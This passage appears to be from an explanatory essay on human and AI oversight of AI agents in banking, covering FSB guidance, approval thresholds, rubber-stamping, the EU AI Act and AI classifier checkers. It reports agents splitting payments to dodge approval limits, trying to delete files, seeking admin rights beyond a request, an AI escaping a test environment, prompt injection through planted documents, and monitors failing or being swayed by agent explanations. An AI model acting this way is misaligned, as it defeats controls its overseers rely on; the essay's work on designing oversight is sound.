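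The final text removed the comparison. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that firms should instead recognise that agents "do not reason like humans and may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways". Suppose a bank tells an agent to pay all outstanding invoices by Friday, and its software requires approval for payments above $100,000. The agent might split a $240,000 payment into three payments below that limit because that is the fastest way to finish. An employee who did this would probably know she was evading a control, and her manager could discipline her, but the bank cannot rely on either safeguard with an agent.

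Another passage in the final text, quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), warns that agents' actions and capabilities can change if they gain new tools or receive new prompts. Employees rarely change their habits suddenly and in every branch at once.

The FSB has strengthened its draft recommendations on human oversight of AI agents, though CNA's report includes little about how much oversight is enough. The FSB now calls more intensive human oversight "critical" in higher-risk uses and says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. It attributed the changes to feedback on the draft, firms' growing interest in agents and the distinct risks involved. CNA does not list the draft's controls on financial transactions among the changes.

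ABC Color's *El Consejo de Estabilidad Financiera insta a los bancos* (2026) describes two further recommendations. Banks will sometimes need to prohibit an action completely, for example when it exceeds the risk they are willing to take. They should also train and deploy agents in secure environments, such as isolated ones where agents can use only data and tools that staff have already downloaded. An agent that sends payments cannot be fully isolated, so the bank has to limit which systems and other agents it can reach.

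### Turning a trigger into a rule

The table applies the FSB's guidance to the manufacturer from the earlier examples. It lists rules the manufacturer might set for an agent that handles its invoices, using the approval thresholds already worked out.

| Proposed action | What happens |
|---|---|
| Match an invoice with the purchase order | The agent proceeds |
| Pay $3,000 to a known supplier | The agent proceeds |
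| Pay $3,000 to a supplier whose account number has just changed | An employee makes a callback before approving |
| Pay $240,000 to a known supplier | One employee approves |
| Pay $900,000 to a known supplier | Two employees approve |
| Raise its own approval limit | The software refuses |

These triggers depend on more than the amount, because a payment to a changed account is much more likely to be fraudulent.

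The agent should not decide for itself whether a trigger applies, because it will not ask for approval if it mistakes a new account for an old one. Separate software can compare the proposed payment with the supplier record and hold the payment if the account number has changed. It should also add up payments to the same supplier, so that the agent cannot avoid approval by splitting a payment into smaller ones.

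When the software holds a payment, it should show the employee the invoice and the instruction it is about to send. The agent's explanation is a poor substitute because an agent that has misunderstood a payment may still describe it confidently. Citibank's reviewers similarly read emails that wrongly assured them the principal was going to the wash account.

The approval should cover only that instruction, much as dynamic linking ties a payer's code to one amount and payee. Otherwise the agent could change the account number after the employee approved the payment. If nobody responds, the payment should stay on hold.

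The FSB's draft recommends recording an agent's key intermediate steps, possibly including its reasoning at each decision point, the tools and data it used and the outcome. Reviewers can use the record to find out that an agent opened customer files it did not need. For an approved payment, it would also be useful to record which rule held it, who approved it and exactly what that person saw. An auditor could then tell whether the approver overlooked a wrong account number or was never shown it.

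### When the agent changes

Approval thresholds depend on the chance that a payment is bad. A company can estimate that chance from a long record of correct payments, but the record may no longer apply once someone changes the agent's model, tools or instructions.

Suppose the manufacturer requires approval for payments above $100,000 because it estimates p at 1 in 10,000. It then installs a new version of the agent and cannot rule out that p has risen to 1 in 1,000. If each check still costs $5 and the checker still stops half of bad payments, the threshold should fall to $5 / (0.001 × 0.5), or $10,000. If staff then examined 3,000 payments and found nothing wrong, the company could be about 95% confident that p was below 1 in 1,000.

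The draft allows for this by suggesting triggers for moving between forms of oversight, based on measures such as the agent's performance. A firm could therefore go back to approving more payments after each major change, then relax the rule as evidence accumulates.

A bank that rents its model from an AI company may not control when these changes happen. The FSB suggests that firms consider how much human oversight a supplier applies to its updates before choosing it. The bank would also want advance notice of updates so that its staff know when to increase their checks.

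### Detecting rubber-stamping

The FSB's draft also recommends that firms investigate when approvers consistently accept an agent's proposals without changes, which it calls rubber-stamping. It recommends investigating frequent overrides too, because the agent may be pursuing the wrong goal.

The longer an unbroken run of approvals, the stronger the evidence that the checker is not checking carefully. Suppose an agent gets five payments in 1,000 wrong and a careful checker catches 80% of those errors. She would reject about four payments in 1,000. There is a 13% chance that she would find nothing to reject in 500 payments (0.996⁵⁰⁰), so a run of 500 approvals proves little. The chance of 2,000 approvals in a row is only about one in 3,000, so after a run that long her manager should find out whether she is checking the payments carefully.

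If an agent gets only one payment in 10,000 wrong, even a careful checker has an 85% chance of approving 2,000 in a row. Her record will look almost the same as that of someone who approves payments without reading them. Approval logs are therefore least useful for judging the checkers who supervise the most reliable agents.

Faulty test payments would give the firm better evidence. They would also help with another of the FSB's suggestions, to reward staff for the quality of their oversight. Staff rewarded for the number of payments they reject might reject good ones, but a bank could safely reward them for finding planted errors while approving the genuine payments.

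The draft recommends that staff who monitor an AI system after deployment should not have helped design or develop it. This resembles segregation of duties. A designer has an interest in showing that the system works, and may hold the same mistaken belief that caused an error.

### Actions that never reach an approver

An approval rule for payments does not cover everything an agent can do. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case study in the final report about a large life insurance company. During testing, people could manipulate the company's agents into trying to access unauthorized systems, and one agent tried to delete data files.

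Deleting a file has no payment value, so a rule that requires approval above $100,000 would not send the deletion to a checker. The insurer could prevent it by letting the agent read files but not delete them. The FSB's draft calls this principle least privilege and applies it to sub-agents, the additional agents that an agent uses for parts of its task. Otherwise, an agent that could not delete a file itself might get a sub-agent to do it.

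An attacker may also tamper with the list of approvers. The draft describes a hypothetical scenario from a British industry and government group in which a criminal uses AI to bypass a firm's internal controls and create staff accounts, then steals data and makes unauthorised transactions through them. Dual approval fails if the criminal can create both a maker and a checker, because the software will record two approvals although neither employee exists. A firm could reduce this risk by requiring two existing employees to approve any new account with payment rights, and by checking those accounts against its payroll.

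Regulators have reason to worry about agents that get around controls. CNA cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The incident suggests that a bank should keep payment credentials out of an agent's reach instead of trusting the agent to ask for approval. But it did not happen at a bank, and it is weak evidence of how often a payment agent would do something similar.

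### Comments from outside the FSB

FSB (2026) lists the American Bankers Association and the Association of German Banks among the organisations that commented on the draft. The Global Financial Markets Association, an industry group, welcomed the consultation in its response (GFMA, 2026).

Foveal Risk Advisory criticised the draft for treating human oversight entirely as a matter of internal control. If a bank's agent wrongly sends $500 from a customer's account, a log helps the bank find the mistake and a kill switch helps it prevent another, but neither determines whether the customer gets her money back. Foveal wanted the FSB to recognise liability to outsiders for an agent's unauthorised actions as a separate risk.

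Customers may also use their own agents. If the manufacturer gives an agent its maker's login, the bank may be unable to tell that an agent entered the payment. If the agent also has the checker's login, it can satisfy the bank's dual control without anyone at the company reading the payment. The FSB wrote its practices for agents that financial firms adopt, so they do not resolve who should pay for a mistake by a customer's agent. Under Article 4A, the answer for US business wires would depend largely on the security procedure the company agreed with its bank.

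The guidance may matter even though no firm has to follow it. In *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*, the law firm Linklaters expects that supervisors may come to use the practices to judge whether firms meet their existing obligations. Courts could conceivably do the same. In the Choice Escrow case, non-binding guidance from US bank regulators helped determine who bore the loss of $440,000.

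### Two people to confirm a face

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act (2024) contains an explicit two-person rule, but it applies to remote biometric identification, not payments. This includes software that compares faces on a camera with a list of wanted people. Nobody using such a system may act on a match unless it has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons" with the necessary competence, training and authority.

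If a stadium's software identifies a visitor as someone banned for violence, two people must separately compare the images and reach the same conclusion before he can be turned away. This is stricter than ordinary payment approval, where the checker usually sees the maker's answer and may simply accept it. However, the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, allow the person operating the system to be one of the two.

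The second review may help less than it seems to, because the software selects visitors who resemble someone on the list. If the first guard misjudges a face, the second is more likely to misjudge it too, as with payments that are hard to check.

The rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. The EU has postponed the application of Article 14(5) from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

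Most uses of AI in banks fall outside Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act. A customer who unlocks a banking app with her face is proving her identity, which the Act treats differently from identifying an unknown person in a crowd. The Act classifies software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so it requires human oversight, but it does not require two people to confirm each decision. Article 14(5) also does not require anyone to approve a payment that an AI agent has prepared.

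## Whether the precedent carries over to AI agents

The record of second approvals in finance could justify three different policies for AI agents. A company might require a person to approve every consequential action, expect such approvals to disappear as agents do more work, or require approval only for exceptions and for large or unfamiliar risks. Each policy has a respectable argument behind it, but each argument relies on one premise that is much weaker than the rest.

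### Approval for every consequential action

The argument for universal approval runs as follows:

1. Finance has a second person approve acts that could cause large losses nobody can reverse.
2. That approval prevents more loss than it costs.
3. The consequential actions of AI agents resemble those acts in the ways that make approval work.
4. Companies should therefore have a person approve each consequential action an agent proposes.

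Premise 1 describes common practice fairly well, although the law rarely requires it. Article 4A lets US companies refuse dual control, and Germany's two-vote rule covers risky loans rather than payments.

Premise 2 is true of some acts and false of others. By the break-even rule, requiring approval was worthwhile for the $240,000 wire but not for a $3,000 payment, though both results used invented error rates. Approval also prevents little if the checker has no independent evidence, as at Citibank.

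Premise 3 is close to true for an agent that drafts a wire transfer, since the checker sees the same payee, account number and amount whether a person or an agent entered them. It is much more doubtful for the other things agents do.

### Differences between agents and employees

A checker can compare each field of a wire transfer with a document, but many of an agent's actions have no such fields. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files, gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py". The request looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. It also has no dollar amount, so a company cannot apply a payment threshold to it.

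Mistakes can spread further when copies of one model do the work. If one clerk out of 50 misunderstands a new discount rule, she might get 200 invoices a day wrong. If 50 copies of a model replace the clerks and all misunderstand the rule, they will get 10,000 a day wrong. But repetition also makes the error easier to discover. If each review has an independent 20% chance of catching it, the chance that the first 20 reviews all miss it is about 1% (0.8²⁰). Reviewing a sample might therefore be enough, provided that whoever notices the error can stop every copy.

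Dual approval deters a dishonest clerk largely because a colleague might report him. An agent has no career or savings to lose, so approval cannot deter it in this way. The agent has no use for stolen money, but a criminal who wants the money can plant instructions in a document the agent reads, and nothing that happens to the agent will deter him. Approval therefore has to work almost entirely by catching an agent's bad actions.

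Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026) argue in *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* that accountability does not transfer to software, so a named person and a governing body remain responsible for what they allowed the agent to do.

An agent may also write the explanation its approver reads, and that explanation may sound confident even when the action is a mistake. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that use harmless-looking summaries to exploit reviewers' trust in automation. Gong and colleagues would give the agent's explanation no weight in deciding whether an action may go ahead.

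A reviewer who approves actions one at a time can also miss their combined effect. Suppose an agent asks to read a customer's file, then to compress it, then to upload something to a file-sharing site the company often uses. Each request might be acceptable, but together they leak the customer's data. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, points out that existing permission systems judge each request separately. Tallam wants them to take account of the whole session, so that an agent that has read confidential data can no longer send anything outside the company. Companies similarly add up payments to one supplier to catch large payments split into smaller ones. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) applies the idea to human reviewers, with an approval screen that links a request to the agent's earlier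 steps and shows their combined consequence.

### What people do at approval prompts

Premise 3 also depends on people reviewing an agent's proposals with reasonable care. The most detailed figures concern Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which traditionally asked its user before running commands or changing files. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave a figure of 93%.

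As with payment checkers, a high approval rate alone does not show that users are careless, since most commands may be harmless. Let q be the share of commands that a user should reject and d the share of those that she catches. If she never rejects a good command, the share she approves is

1 − q × d.

From an approval rate of 97%, we can infer only that the user caught bad commands equal to 3% of all commands. That would happen if about 3.3% of commands were bad and the user caught 90% of them, or if 22% were bad and the user caught 13.6%.

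Planting a bad command, like a faulty test payment, can distinguish users who check requests from those who approve them without checking. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

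This is good evidence that people click past obvious dangers, but the manufacturer's checker might do better. The testers weren't risking their own files and were trying to finish a coding task, whereas reviewing payments is part of the checker's job. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its agent can work safely without interruptions.

Claude Code's users are much more critical of plans than of single commands, and they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. This may be because a user can compare a plan with what she wants, while a single command may mean little to her. Plans may also be wrong more often, or depend more on taste.

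The reports of damaged files point to both habit and poor information. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining its effect on the files. Some cases involved both.

### Whether approval can survive the volume

People who expect approvals to disappear can argue from the history of straight-through processing:

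1. Finance stopped approving individual payments where volume made approval cost more than it saved.
2. Agents will take many more actions than employees do.
3. People cannot review actions much faster than they do now.
4. Human approval of each action will therefore not last.

Premise 1 is true, but it omits that banks replaced the approvals with standard message formats, automatic limits and reconciliation. An agent that can run any command may be subject to none of these controls. A company that drops approval only because it is expensive leaves out the replacement controls that were part of the precedent.

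Premise 2 is true of an agent's steps but less clearly true of its consequential actions. The Asian Banker reports that the FSB's draft guidance says an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards one goal. But if the manufacturer has an agent handle its payments, the agent may take 300 steps to prepare the $240,000 wire to the supplier, and the checker still has one payment to approve.

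Premise 3 has more support. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. New users automatically approve everything in about 20% of sessions and grant more autonomy with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The Singapore Consensus adds that experienced users also interrupt agents more often, so some may have switched from approving actions to supervising agents.

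Review is also expensive compared with the agent itself. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* estimates that human oversight accounts for 70 to 75% of the variable cost of running a banking customer-service agent. Tokens, the units of text AI companies charge for, often account for 20 to 25%. These percentages exclude fixed costs such as infrastructure and maintenance.

Oversight can account for a large share of the cost and still be inexpensive. If the tokens for one conversation cost 5 cents, oversight in these proportions would cost about 16 cents. In McKinsey's illustration of a customer opening a bank account, the total cost falls from $50–$150 to $10–$30, even though two to four teams still provide oversight.

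McKinsey expects people to review only 10 to 20% of the runs in customer onboarding. If reviewing 15% of runs accounted for 72.5% of an agent's variable costs, reviewing all of them would make those costs about five times as high. The estimate is rough because McKinsey's figures for the review rate and the share of costs may describe different agents.

The volume of agent actions is therefore a good reason not to require approval for every step. It is a much weaker reason not to require approval for rare and expensive actions, because giving work to an agent doesn't necessarily make those more common. The 80 cases of damaged files in which users had let agents proceed without asking also suggest that people sometimes give up a control they still need.

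### Whether an AI can be the checker

A company could keep a check on every action by assigning it to another AI. In Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic made the default for many users in August 2026, an AI classifier reviews potentially harmful actions and blocks those it flags as dangerous or unauthorised.

The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands, or 89%. Having a person review the 116 it allowed would have added little, since the testers caught only six of them.

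The classifier did somewhat worse on real cases. Anthropic collected 52 actions in which its agents had gone beyond what employees wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

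Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the classifier so that the agent cannot use them to get an action approved. In tests, the classifier was worse at catching unwanted actions when it saw those explanations and the output of the agent's tools. A company could reasonably try something similar with human checkers by showing them the original request and the proposed action before the agent's explanation.

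An AI checker may also share the agent's mistakes. Suppose two models are each wrong with probability m, and their errors have correlation ρ. When one is wrong, the chance that the other is wrong too is

ρ + (1 − ρ) × m.

This is the earlier formula for shared errors with ρ in place of b, the share of the maker's errors that the checker cannot catch.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested how well three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, picked the better of two responses in 400 pairs. The models were 91 to 93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. When one model was wrong, there was therefore about a 60% chance that a second was also wrong (0.56 + 0.44 × 0.08), compared with 8% if their errors were unrelated.

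In the earlier example, a checker who missed 20% of errors let through 10 of 50 wrong payments. With b at 0.56, that checker would let through 32. Judging written responses is a different task from checking payments, so the real figure could be much lower or higher.

Choosing a checker from a different company helps less than one might hope. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared 15 models on maths, science and general-knowledge questions. *SynthAVE* (2026) compared AI judges of product data for online shops. The table gives the average correlations between models' errors in each of these studies and among Hossain and colleagues' leading models.

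| Task | Models from the same family | Models from different families |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the better response | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Maths, science and general knowledge | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Judging product data | 0.53 | 0.34 |

A weaker checker may be more independent. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight models, which anyone can download. But the small models were right only 66% of the time. Given the different error rates, such a checker would miss roughly 45% of a leading model's errors, which is better than 60%. It would also wrongly flag about a third of the correct answers.

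In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. The 60% figure leaves out questions that only one model got wrong, so it is higher than the share of a maker's errors that a checker would repeat. For example, if a checker is wrong on 20% of the questions the maker got wrong, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those, it repeats 12% of the maker's errors. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so better models will not necessarily be more independent checkers.

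Adding more AI checkers has the same limit as adding more people who share a belief. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Chen found 17 of 330 maths problems that all 67 models in a larger test got wrong, so no vote among those models could have corrected the errors.

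People's errors may be more varied than those of AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three AI models, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. These figures compare models with models and people with people, so they don't measure how often a human checker would repeat an agent's mistake. A checker who relied on the agent's explanation would presumably repeat its mistakes more often.

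Giving the checker different evidence may matter as much as giving it a different model. Tieman and Markou argue in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) that a comparison of two systems should cover their instructions, memory and tools as well as their models. A checker that runs on the same model as the agent but reads last year's supplier contract could catch a false account number that the agent took from an email.

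Some checks need no AI. Gong and colleagues simulated 36 attempts to get unauthorised transactions through, for example by changing the recipient or omitting an approval. An agent with direct access to the payment system let all 36 through, and one with checks built into its own workflow let 20 through. A separate program with fixed rules stopped all 36 and accepted all eight legitimate requests. The perfect score is unsurprising, because the program's rules covered the attacks in the test and no live AI model took part. The test shows that fixed rules can enforce a written condition, but they would not detect a well-forged invoice.

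### Approval by tier

The argument for keeping people only where they are most useful is as follows:

1. Finance kept people for exceptions and for large or unfamiliar risks, where an hour of their attention prevents the most loss.
2. Companies can identify the corresponding actions by agents before they happen.
3. People will review those few actions carefully.
4. Companies should therefore require approval for those actions and let agents proceed with the rest.

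Premise 1 fits the history well. The executives in PYMNTS's *Four Payments Executives Define Where Automation Still Needs Human Approval* expect the same division of work with AI, with software taking over routine approvals while employees remain responsible for exceptions and unusual exposures.

One large bank has people approve an agent's rules instead of individual transactions. According to The Asian Banker, the agent proposes rules for detecting fraud, working with a system that monitors more than 80 million signals a day. Analysts approve each new rule before it takes effect. The system helped cut the bank's fraud losses by over 20% in half a year, but that figure does not show how much the human approvals contributed.

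However, finance's record with exceptions is mixed, since reviewers missed the errors in both the Revlon payment and the $81 trillion credit.

Premise 2 is the weakest part of the argument. Software can easily recognise a payment above $100,000 or a new account number, but an agent's other actions are harder to sort. Claude Code sorts them partly by whether the user can undo them. The agent may read files and edit those inside the user's project without review, because the user can check and reverse the edits later. Commands and most actions outside the project go to the classifier. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and ask the user, much as a failed payment goes to an exception queue.

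The danger of an action can depend on what the user asked for. Anthropic describes an agent that was asked to set up read-only access to billing data and tried to use a role with full administrative control. Granting a role is a routine task, and this attempt was dangerous only because it went far beyond the request. A rule based on the type of action would have to hold either every such grant for approval or none of them. Some dangerous actions will therefore fall in the routine tier, so the company needs limits and backups there too.

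Premise 3 is plausible but far from certain. Fewer prompts should help, because Anthropic's testers did much worse late in a session. But even early on they missed about five dangerous commands in six, so a company cannot rely on fewer prompts alone. It also has to show the approver what the action will do and give her something to compare it with.

People may be more careful when a mistake would affect their colleagues. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all of his own coding, but when the agent reviews a colleague's code, he reads each review before his colleague sees it. One example chosen by the vendor is weak evidence, but his choice makes sense, since he can undo a bad change to his own code more easily than the effects of a misleading comment that a colleague has already acted on.

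A company may also want a person's approval for reasons other than catching errors. Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB argues in The Business Times article *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* that banks should be able to explain which risk each human checkpoint controls. He accepts that a checkpoint may be necessary for audit or accountability even if the reviewer rarely intervenes.
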